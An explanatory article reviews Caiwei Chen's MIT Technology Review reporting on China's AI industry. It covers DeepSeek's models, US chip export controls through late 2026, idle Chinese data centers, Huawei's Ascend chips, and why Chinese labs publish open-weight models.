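# Caiwei Chen's MIT Technology Review reporting on China's AI industry

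## Caiwei Chen's career, sources and view of a US–China AI race

Caiwei Chen is a journalist who covers China for *MIT Technology Review*. Chen started there in January 2025, the month DeepSeek, a Hangzhou AI company little known outside China, released a model that rivaled some of the best American ones. Since then Chen has reported on how Chinese companies build AI while the US government restricts their supply of chips, why many of them give their models away, and how people in China use the models. Much of the argument about these subjects is in English but much of the evidence is in Chinese, so a reporter who works in both languages has some influence over what American readers believe about them.

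### Career

Chen covered internet culture before AI. According to Talking Biz News' *Rest of World hires Chen as China reporter*, Chen was born in Xiangyang and earned degrees from China Agricultural University in Beijing and the University of Colorado Denver, then a master's in oral history at Columbia. Chen hosted a Mandarin-language podcast about how cultures change online and wrote regularly for Chaoyang Trap, a newsletter about everyday life on the Chinese internet. Chen also freelanced for Wired, Protocol, the South China Morning Post and other publications; an author page at TechNode, a site about Chinese technology, also lists Rolling Stone and Vice. Rest of World, which covers technology outside the West, then hired Chen as its China reporter, based in New York.

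*MIT Technology Review* hired Chen from there to cover Chinese technology, according to *MIT Tech Review hires Chen as a tech reporter* (Roush, 2025), published on January 2, 2025. Chen had probably not written for the magazine before, since neither Roush's list of Chen's earlier outlets nor the older author biographies include it. The oldest article on Chen's author page at the magazine's Italian edition dates from April 2025, but that page omits Chen's January 2025 article on DeepSeek, so it can't show whether Chen wrote for the magazine earlier.

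The masthead of MIT Technology Review's January/February 2026 issue, *10 Breakthrough Technologies*, lists Chen as "reporter (China)", and Chen's byline was still appearing in April 2026. Chen also covers subjects other than AI. The Italian edition's selection includes articles on sodium-ion batteries, the disposal of old electric-car batteries and Cathy Tie, the bride of the scientist who made the first gene-edited babies, as well as a few AI stories with no particular link to China, such as the launch of Google's Gemini 3.

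### How Chen reports

Chen reads the Chinese business press, including 36Kr and LatePost, and relays its findings in English. In the January 2025 article on DeepSeek's R1 model, for instance, Chen cited 36Kr's estimate of the company's stock of Nvidia chips alongside a much higher one from an American analyst. This is useful to readers who don't know Chinese, but repeating 36Kr's estimate in English doesn't make it more reliable.

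Chen relies more on interviews. The R1 article quotes a former DeepSeek employee, and her March 2025 article on idle data centers opens with a project manager who had watched traders offer restricted Nvidia chips on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. Such sources know things that no company would put in a press release. Some speak anonymously, which is understandable when they are discussing a gray market or an employer, but readers cannot judge how much these people were in a position to see.

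Chen also tests products. In the best-known test, in March 2025, Chen gave the AI agent Manus three practical assignments. A trial like this shows what a product can do for one user on a given day, but not how often it fails.

Chen has used AI in reporting. In The Open Notebook's *Key Questions for Journalists to Consider Before Using Generative AI* (2025), a tip sheet for science journalists, Chen described a project with the City University of New York's AI Journalism Labs that tracked unusual data-related jobs in China. Chen and a collaborator asked ChatGPT to help them code a crawler, a program that collects web pages, to gather job postings. Chen kept asking it to explain the code as if to a college freshman. Chen also sometimes used ChatGPT to explain jargon while researching a feature, or as a reminder of what was in a long book, but warned that its answers are not authoritative. Chen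 added that parents had said a chatbot can help children with dyslexia by turning an article into a conversation.

### Terms

A large language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns a prompt into a reply. During training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests.

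Training and inference both run mostly on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia makes most of the GPUs used for AI. To train a large model, thousands of GPUs have to work on the same problem and keep exchanging results, so the speed of the links between chips matters a great deal. Inference is often limited by how fast a chip can read the weights from its own memory. A chip can therefore be poor for one job and good for the other, which has repeatedly complicated US export rules.

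A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The extra steps improve results in mathematics and programming but make each answer more expensive, which shifts some demand for chips from training to inference.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and adapt it. Chen often calls such models open source, though strictly that term requires more, usually the training code and information about the data. The looser usage is common and has consequences. The Open Notebook mentions, for example, that critics faulted DeepSeek for a lack of transparency even as the company described itself as open source. Chen's articles also often refer to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and to AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves,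 for example by browsing the web.

### The exchange with John Thornhill

Chen discusses the idea of an AI race most fully in *The State of AI: Is China about to win the race?*, an exchange with John Thornhill, the innovation editor of the Financial Times. MIT Technology Review and the Financial Times published it jointly in November 2025.

Thornhill argued, mainly from trends, that it would be rash to bet against China. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, Chinese work received 22.6% of all citations to AI publications in 2023, against 13% for American work, and China accounted for 69.7% of AI patents. Thornhill accepted that the US was ahead on other measures, with 50 of the 100 most-cited publications to China's 34, and 40 notable models produced by its institutions in 2024 to China's 15. But the talent gap was closing, as the US share of top AI researchers fell from 59%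 in 2019 to 42% in 2022 while China's rose from 11% to 28%. Thornhill expected China to do best at applying open-weight models, and later at robots and drones, where its manufacturing base would help. Thornhill raised a political doubt with Chen, asking how far social control would hold the technology back.

Chen agreed that the US led in frontier research and infrastructure, and called chips China's biggest bottleneck, but questioned whether leading at the frontier decides who wins. Chen drew on *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Ding argues that the lasting advantage from a general-purpose technology such as electricity goes to the country that spreads it most widely through its economy, whether or not that country invented it. Chen thought China was well placed by this measure. Local governments and large companies were already using reasoning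 models in administration, logistics and finance, universities were teaching AI skills, and surveys found people in China more optimistic about AI than people in the US or Britain. Chen said only that social control remained a factor, and pointed to a new generation of founders who build for foreign markets from the start.

Thornhill and Chen disagree less than the title suggests. Neither disputes the other's facts, and both expect China to be strong in applications. But Thornhill counts research output, people and models, and treats the contest as one race with a likely winner, while Chen sees at least two races and thinks the US can win one without winning the other.

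Chen's measure seems better for judging economic effects, but the exchange contains little evidence for it. A city government has installed a reasoning model, but that doesn't show that anyone's work has changed, and optimism about AI doesn't show that people are using it. Citing Ding for this conclusion is also awkward, because he has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, and that the usual innovation rankings therefore overstate its position. Chen's own reporting had shown local governments backing data centers that then stood idle, which ought to lower confidence that top-down coordination gets technology used. Thornhill's numbers have problems too. Patent counts measure how much is filed, and total citations are a poor guide to who can train the strongest model.

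Others were making similar claims at the time. Starrs and Slabaugh (2025), in *Will China win the AI race?*, discuss a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "China is going to win the AI race". Huang cited China's energy supply and research talent, and the risk that the American ban on selling it the best chips would spur Beijing to catch up. He later softened the remark, and Nvidia stood to gain from looser export rules, so his remark is weak evidence about who is ahead. Wilkins, in *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*, reports a newer Stanford finding that China "appears to have nearly erased any US lead". If that finding holds, it strengthens Thornhill's case about the trend, but it isn't evidence for or against Chen's view of diffusion.

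### US export controls from 2022 to late 2026

The chip bottleneck Chen described results largely from American policy, which has changed so often that any statement about which chips Chinese companies can buy needs a date.

The main controls began on October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, announced a rule to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips or make its own. BIS used an "interim final" rule, which lets it enforce new controls before the public comment period ends. According to *Export Controls* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, one reason was to stop buyers from stockpiling in the meantime.

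Nvidia then redesigned its products to fit under the limits. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces the sequence:

- The 2022 rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. For China the company made the A800 and H800, in which it cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek used the H800.
- In 2023 BIS brought those chips under control as well, partly by looking at a chip's total processing performance and its performance density. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has fewer cores but fast memory, and so suits inference.
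- In 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the kind that makes chips like the H20 useful for AI, and added 140 Chinese entities to its Entity List of organizations that need a license to buy controlled goods.

The US both tightened and loosened its chip export controls in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system meant to stop China from getting computing power through third countries, including by renting it from cloud providers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, which had never been enforced. The administration also required a license for Nvidia's H20 chip, then in August approved sales on condition that the government receive 15% of the proceeds. Meanwhile, Beijing voiced security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for the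 Chinese market.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a 25% payment. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the chips come from factories in Taiwan, enter the US for testing by an independent laboratory, and incur a 25% import tariff before they go on to China. Under a BIS rule of January 15, 2026, the agency reviews license applications case by case instead of presuming it will deny them. The arrangement's legality is uncertain because the export control statute bars fees in connection with licenses and the Constitution bars taxes on exports.

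US approval of Nvidia's H200 exports to China did not lead to many sales. In July 2026, Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that Beijing was set to allow limited purchases, which analysts saw as temporary relief for companies short of training chips, not a retreat from self-sufficiency. That month, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licenses followed in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

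Chinese companies could still rent time on advanced GPUs in countries such as Malaysia, without any chip crossing the Chinese border. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved to restrict this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt. The rule also requires licenses for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies with American headquarters or parents, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

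The new rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A day earlier, The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Nvidia had halted even the shipments Washington allowed. Its chief executive at the time did not explain why or say whether the halt would be permanent.

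## DeepSeek, US chip export controls and China's idle data centers

Three of Chen's articles cover how US chip restrictions affected Chinese AI. The first is about DeepSeek's R1 model, the second about a glut of data centers, and the third about DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026.

### R1 and the efficiency argument

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, although DeepSeek had far fewer advanced chips than OpenAI. In *How a top Chinese AI model overcame US sanctions* (January 2025), Chen wrote that US export controls appeared to be pushing companies like DeepSeek to become more efficient, pool resources and collaborate, rather than weakening Chinese AI.

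The most direct evidence came from Zihan Wang, a former DeepSeek employee, who told Chen that the company had to rework its training process to reduce the strain on its GPUs, which Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. This is good evidence that the controls changed what DeepSeek's engineers worked on, but weaker evidence that the controls made DeepSeek more efficient than it would otherwise have been, because every lab wants cheaper training. DeepSeek also used a mixture-of-experts design, which saves money on any chip because only a fraction of the model's weights process each token (a word or part of one).

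Chen also described a stockpile of Nvidia A100s that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had built up before the US banned their export to China. 36Kr estimated it at over 10,000 chips, and Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis at 50,000 or more. UTS's *DeepSeek*, an article on the site of an Australian university, repeats these estimates as a range and credits it to MIT Technology Review, although both came from elsewhere. Both could be right, because they may count different chips. Patel had earlier spoken of 50,000 GPUs from Nvidia's newer Hopper generation, which includes the H800.

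Either way, the stockpile makes R1 a poor test of the controls. DeepSeek bought its A100s before the first rule and could buy H800s legally until late 2023. R1 shows what a good team could do with chips the rules had not yet blocked, but it is weak evidence of what a lab could do without them.

*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, points to another cause that predates the controls. DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, is a hedge fund that trades using deep learning and was already ranked top in China in 2019. Such firms often run their own data centers, so DeepSeek started with both the machines and people who knew how to get the most from them.

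Chen's third piece of evidence was Liang's estimate that Chinese companies might need four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result. Liang attributed one doubling to less efficient training and another to less efficient use of data. Because both are shortfalls in efficiency rather than in chips, the estimate implies that if scarcity was making Chinese labs more efficient, it had not yet made them as efficient as their foreign rivals by mid-2024, almost two years after the controls began. According to UTS, Liang also called the chip ban DeepSeek's "main challenge", which suggests that it had not helped on balance.

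Commentators disagreed about the policy implications. A Brookings commentary agreed with Chen that the controls had given Chinese engineers a strong reason to do more with fewer resources. CSIS and Just Security, a law and security forum, argued that computing power still mattered, and that the controls therefore did too.

These positions can both be true, because the controls could have caused the innovation and still kept China behind. Suppose scarcity leads a company to a method that halves the cost of training. A rival with ten times as many chips can adopt the method too, especially if the company publishes it as DeepSeek did, and the rival still has ten times as much computing power.

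DeepSeek, the lab best known for efficiency, roughly tripled its training compute between V3, the model it turned into R1, and the larger V4 model, which fits the view that computing power still matters. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active weight per token. V3 had 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives 49 billion active weights and 33 trillion tokens for the larger V4 model, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek also estimated in the report that V4's reasoning trailed the best closed models by three to six months.

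### Why new data centers stood idle

In March 2025, two months after the article on R1, Chen wrote that much of China's new AI computing capacity, reportedly up to 80%, was unused. According to the article, *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom. Now many stand unused*, more than 500 projects were announced in 2023 and 2024, and at least 150 of them were running by the end of 2024.

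Chen starts her explanation with local officials, who advance by impressing their superiors during fairly short postings and so favor projects that show quick results. A data center counts as an achievement when it opens, even if no one rents its machines. After the pandemic and the property slump, officials needed a new source of growth, and the excitement over ChatGPT led them to AI.

Many of those who took up the offer knew little about computing. They included property contractors and Lotus, a maker of monosodium glutamate. Running thousands of GPUs as one system is difficult, and a center built by people who have never done it may be useless for training a large model even if its chips are good.

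Some investors had little interest in AI, but a data center could bring them subsidized electricity, cheap land and government-backed loans. Some companies, Chen reported, sold electricity meant for AI back to the grid at a markup, which meant they could make money even from an empty building.

Then demand shifted from training to inference. The builders had expected hundreds of companies to train their own models, but Chen cited a Chinese newspaper's finding that only about 10% of the 144 companies registered to develop large language models, or roughly 14, were still investing heavily in training by the end of 2024. R1 gave the others even less reason to continue, since they could download a strong model for free. Training can happen anywhere with cheap power, which is why builders put many centers in the interior. But users notice delays when they are waiting for an answer, so operators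 prefer to run inference close to the big cities, and often on different hardware.

The prices Chen collected show how quickly renting out AI servers became less profitable. At the peak, an H100 chip cost up to 200,000 yuan on the black market, or 1.6 million yuan for the eight in a typical server. The server rented for about 180,000 yuan a month, enough to cover the cost of the chips in about 9 months. By early 2025 the rent had fallen to 75,000 yuan, and covering that cost took more than 21 months. These estimates exclude electricity, staff and the rest of the server, and assume a tenant every month. At the lower rent, an owner with a tenant only a fifth of the time would need almost nine years, and the chips would be obsolete by then.

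Low rents explain the losses better than they explain the idleness, though. A company that already owns chips is better off renting them out at any price above the cost of running them, so they would sit idle only if rents fell below that cost or nobody wanted them. Chen heard of operators who left facilities off for fear of losing more money, and the mismatch with inference suggests that some capacity had no customers at any reasonable price.

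Chen took the 80% figure from two Chinese outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, not from official statistics. It is an upper limit ("up to") and covers only new capacity. "Unused" could mean that nobody had switched the machines on, that nobody had rented them, or that customers had rented them and left them mostly idle. The article makes a convincing case that there was a large surplus, but multiplying 80% by China's total computing power would not show how large it was.

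China had many idle chips despite a shortage, mostly because the leading labs needed large, closely linked clusters of recent GPUs, while the surplus consisted largely of smaller or badly built clusters, some far from users. Combining clusters in different cities was also difficult because the links between them are too slow for ordinary training.

By 2026 the shortage had reached inference too. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Chinese developers were raising prices and withdrawing unlimited-use subscriptions, after American companies had taken similar steps to manage surging demand. DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for the smaller V4-Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Republic World's *China's DeepSeek To Make Permanent 75% Price Cut*. So the glut Chen described was in particular kinds of capacity in early 2025, and her account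 doesn't describe the market a year later.

### How V4 saves computing power and memory

Chen wrote about DeepSeek again in April 2026, in *Three reasons why DeepSeek's new model matters*. Chen reports that the model, V4, handles very long texts efficiently and can run on Chinese chips, both of which bear on the chip shortage.

Language models need a lot of memory and computation to handle long texts. A model stores a set of numbers for every token, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the text again each time it writes the next one. The cache grows with the text. A standard model also uses the entries for all earlier tokens to produce each new one, so the computation grows as well. An AI agent that works through a large body of code can easily accumulate hundreds of thousands of tokens.

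Chen explained that V4 compresses older text. *DeepSeek-V4* sets out the method, which combines two kinds of compression in alternating layers of the model:

- In one kind of layer, the model merges the entries for every 4 tokens into one, using weights it learned in training. A small component then scores the merged entries and passes on only the most relevant. With a million tokens there are about 250,000 merged entries, of which V4-Pro reads 1,024.
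- In the other kind, the model merges the entries for every 128 tokens into one. That leaves fewer than 8,000 for a million tokens, and the model reads them all.

Both also keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent text usually matters most.

But merging may blur a detail that turns out to matter. DeepSeek's test results are somewhat reassuring. On LongBench-V2, which tests understanding of long texts, the base version of V4-Flash scored 44.7, compared with 40.2 for its predecessor V3.2, although V4-Flash is less than half the size. DeepSeek ran these tests itself. It also changed the training data, so the scores can't isolate the effect of compression.

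Chen reported that with a million tokens V4 needs 27% of V3.2's computing power and 10% of its memory. Both numbers match the technical report, but they are narrower than they sound. The 27% is an estimate of the arithmetic V4-Pro needs to produce one token when a million are already in its context, and doesn't include training. With a short prompt V4-Pro probably needs more arithmetic than V3.2, because it uses 49 billion weights per token instead of 37 billion. The 10% covers only the KV cache. An operator also has to keep the weights in memory, and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion of them, compared with 671 billion for V3.2. With a million tokens, V4-Flash needs even less than V4-Pro, at 10% of V3.2's arithmetic and 7% of its cache.

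So the savings are real for long jobs, the kind agents do, but V4 doesn't run on a tenth of the hardware. DeepSeek continued this work in September 2026 with V4.1-Flash. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model's main cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs, so the cache for a million tokens fits in less than a gigabyte.

Some of V4's engineering especially suits restricted chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, chips spend much of their time sending data to one another, and Nvidia had to cut the speed of these links to make the H800. DeepSeek split the work into small batches, so that chips compute on one while sending the next. It calculates that each gigabyte per second of link speed is then enough to keep up with 6.1 trillion operations per second, and that faster links bring little benefit. This supports Chen's original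 argument better than most of the evidence in the R1 article, although companies with unrestricted chips would also want to reduce their need for link speed.

### Huawei's chips and V4's price

Ascend is Huawei's line of AI chips and the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Chen reported that Ascend chips could run V4 but appeared to have been used for only part of its training. *DeepSeek-V4* is consistent with this but is limited evidence. DeepSeek writes that it "validated" its method of overlapping communication and computation on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and gives speedups for inference. But the version of that code it released was for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and its description of the software it used for training and inference refers repeatedly to Nvidia's tools. DeepSeek therefore probably did most of the training on Nvidia GPUs. Testing one component on Ascend also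 doesn't show that DeepSeek could serve millions of customers with those chips.

At launch DeepSeek made a prediction that offers a test of how much Huawei could help. V4-Pro's price, it said, should fall sharply once Huawei shipped large numbers of Ascend 950 supernodes, which are groups of chips linked closely enough to work as one machine, in the second half of 2026. The price has since changed three times:

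| Date in 2026 | Output price for V4-Pro requests (yuan per million tokens) | Model that answered |
|---|---|---|
| April | 24 | V4-Pro preview |
| May | 6 | V4-Pro preview |
| August | 27 at peak hours, 13.5 off-peak | Finished V4-Pro |
| September | 8 at peak hours, 4 off-peak | V4.1-Flash |

DeepSeek's first price cut came too early to be the one it had predicted. On May 22 the company made a temporary 75% discount permanent, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026). Digital Pakistan noted that DeepSeek did not confirm that a better supply of Ascend 950s had made this possible. The company had other reasons to cut prices, including impressing investors and undercutting rivals.

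DeepSeek raised its prices in August, when the new hardware was supposed to be making V4 cheaper. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) puts the largest increase at 1,100%, for cached input, which went from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan at peak hours. The peak-hour price of output rose 4.5-fold, to slightly more than the launch price. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reports that the company wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably". In its own notice, DeepSeek (2026) presented the half-price off-peak rate as a way to schedule work more flexibly. The company would have little reason to offer that discount if it had chips to spare at peak hours.

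The price fell again in September, this time because DeepSeek substituted a different model. From September 14, it sent V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash and charged the lower Flash rates, which it said it would do until V4.1 Pro arrived. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (Liu, 2026) attributes the lower cost to the model's design. V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion weights per input token and 16 billion per output token, while V4-Pro uses 49 billion for both. DeepSeek said the new model was better and cheaper than V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that early outside tests pointed more to good value for money than to a clear lead in ability.

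So customers did get a cheaper service, but none of the three changes matches the prediction. The September cut also came before Huawei opened its own cloud service for the Ascend 950 in China. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gave the opening date as September 30. DeepSeek may have received some of the chips earlier, so Huawei may still have contributed. But in October Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, still described DeepSeek as unable to buy the computing power it needed.

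They also said that the two companies benefit each other, because Huawei has chips but no leading AI lab to prove that they work, while DeepSeek has the models and the engineers to write software for them. On September 30, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its main programming tools. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports that on December 1 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run models on Ascend, and said that its own operations had shown the chips could serve customers to the highest standard. Chu writes for the state-run Global Times, and DeepSeek has an interest in Huawei's success, but other engineers can now test the code. This is much stronger evidence that Ascend works for inference than anyone had when Chen wrote about V4.

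Training on Ascend is still mostly a plan. DeepSeek reportedly intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). It also reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Ascend 950s in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026).

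This is a better argument that the export controls backfired than the one about efficiency. By keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China, the US gave Huawei customers it would have struggled to win, and one of them is now improving Huawei's software for everyone. But separate restrictions on chipmaking equipment have limited how many Ascend chips Huawei can make, as Republic World noted, and DeepSeek's August prices suggest that supply was still short. If DeepSeek trains V5 on Ascend at full scale and stays within a few months of the American labs, the case that the controls backfired will be much stronger.

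## Chinese open-weight models and the Chinese state

DeepSeek is one of several Chinese labs that publish their models' weights. *Four Chinese AI startups to watch beyond DeepSeek* (February 2025) included Zhipu, now Z.ai, and ModelBest, which makes small models for phones and other devices. Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models have since become at least as well known. The leading American labs keep the weights of their best models private, and in 2026 Chen wrote two articles about why so many Chinese companies publish theirs.

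### Why the labs give models away

Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier open-weight model at around $200 million, and a lab normally earns nothing when someone else runs a copy. Chen explained what labs gain from releasing their models openly in *What's next for Chinese open-source AI* (February 2026) and *China's open-source bet* (April 2026). A strong free model makes a little-known company famous. Outside developers find the model's faults and build on it, which partly makes up for the lab's shortage of computing power. They also come to like the company, and some later pay to use its models through its own service.

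After R1, the argument about reputation is easy to accept. The argument about computing power holds for inference but much less for training. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a loop in which adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. But a developer who reports a bug saves the lab some engineering time, and the lab still needs its own GPUs to train the next model.

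For inference, outside companies do supply the chips that Chinese labs lack. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand exceeded its capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that once a lab publishes its weights, cloud companies can serve the model on hardware they have already paid for. He added that the chip restrictions make this strategy more attractive but don't fully explain it.

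Later income is the most doubtful benefit because every company that hosts the weights competes with the lab's own service. In November 2026 the chairs of two US House committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Two of its three examples, Airbnb and DoorDash, had never paid a Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Some labs now want a share of the income, and the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) noted that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

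Chen mostly describes companies pursuing their own interests, while the committees call open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. They point to state investment funds and subsidized computing that help the labs bear heavy losses. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes state support as substantial but not guaranteed.

The government encourages openness. Chen reported on what she described as a draft State Council policy that would let universities count students' open-source contributions toward academic credit, and the committees quote a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". But this doesn't show that the state started the practice. DeepSeek was already publishing its weights before R1 made it famous, and Meta had popularized open-weight language models in 2023 without Chinese government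 support. Chen's explanation therefore seems better for why the labs began publishing weights, while state support may matter more for how long they can afford to continue.

### What the adoption figures count

The figure in Chen's reporting that most directly favors China over the US is its share of model downloads. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese models received 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, against 15.86% for American ones. The lead is narrow, and about two-thirds of downloads fall outside both totals. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since an automated testing system may fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. The figure also excludes closed models such as GPT and Claude, where the US is strongest, because nobody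 can download them.

Chen also reported that Chinese open models accounted for nearly 30% of usage on OpenRouter in some weeks. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection. Its data are closer to actual use, because they count the text that models process, and they include closed models. But the 30% figure is a peak, and OpenRouter's customers are unusual because they can switch models easily, which gives them good reason to look for low prices. The data also leave out businesses that buy directly from OpenAI and people who use the ChatGPT app.

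The 80% figure from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is the easiest to misread. It is his impression of the companies he sees, not a survey result, and Chen explains that it applies only to startups that pitch to the firm with open-source models in their products. If a quarter of startups used open-source models, for example, 80% of them would be a fifth of all startups. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* quotes Casado's remark in The Economist, "I'd say 80% chance [they are] using a Chinese open-source model", to support the broader claim that most American startups begin with Chinese models.

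Luong adds that developers had uploaded more than 100,000 adapted versions of Qwen to Hugging Face by March 2026, the most for any family of models. This shows how much people experiment with Qwen, though many of these versions may have few users. Together, the figures are good evidence that Chinese labs had caught up with or passed American ones in open-weight models by early 2026, but much weaker evidence about AI use as a whole.

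### Have the labs stayed open?

In February 2026, Chen predicted that Chinese labs would remain open, their next models would be narrower, and Chinese models would become infrastructure for developers around the world.

The labs have mostly kept their models open. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download in October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), and when Moonshot announced K3, it promised to publish the weights within days. But the labs never opened all their models. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as opening its models only selectively, and Alibaba and Z.ai also keep some of theirs closed.

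Beijing poses the larger threat to the forecast. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story from July, cites three unnamed people who described meetings where officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Two of the sources said that this included open models.

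On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, and companies would have to register before exporting any of them, though the ministry called the proposal routine, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of large models trained on "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", two categories of sensitive information in Chinese law. The draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities.

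Within a week, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release models openly and license them overseas. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the same account said foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and paid APIs, which the restrictions would not cover. A lab would therefore need permission to give away a model's weights but not to sell access to the model. That favors the closed business model that Chinese labs had been undercutting. Chen's forecast has held so far, but under the draft, whether it continues to hold would depend on the government as well as the labs.

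Any new limits would also come too late for models already in circulation, because neither government can recall weights that people have downloaded. The House committees cite an American lab's finding in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. The lab found it about as capable at this as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

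### Narrower models and global infrastructure

Kimi K3 is hard to reconcile with the forecast of narrower models. It has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) presents it as a general model for programming, office work, research and video editing. Moonshot reports that it trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest American models the company tested. Kimi K3 is open only in a limited sense. Moonshot stores each weight in about 4 bits, so the weights alone take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, and it recommends running the model on at least 64 closely linked chips, which a cloud company can do but a hobbyist or small business can't.

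K3 isn't cheap either, as Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens at launch. Willison, in *34 posts tagged “deepseek”*, gives a price of $0.27 for a version of DeepSeek's V4-Flash released around the same time. That version has 304 billion weights and fits in 167 gigabytes. Chinese developers are therefore selling both very large models and fairly small, cheap ones. But V4-Flash is still a general-purpose model, so smaller models aren't necessarily more specialized.

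Much of the specialization happens after a model is released. Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen for customer support on servers in the US. One is an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, and another summarizes support cases. Chen was right that businesses want models for particular jobs, but they can make these themselves from a general model if its weights are available.

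Airbnb's use of Qwen is also good evidence for the infrastructure forecast. The committees drew on company documents, briefings and written answers, so they could see deployments that download counts don't include. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies the committees examined used Chinese models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory. One of the three was Anysphere, whose Cursor tool many programmers use, so some people may be using a Chinese model they didn't choose.

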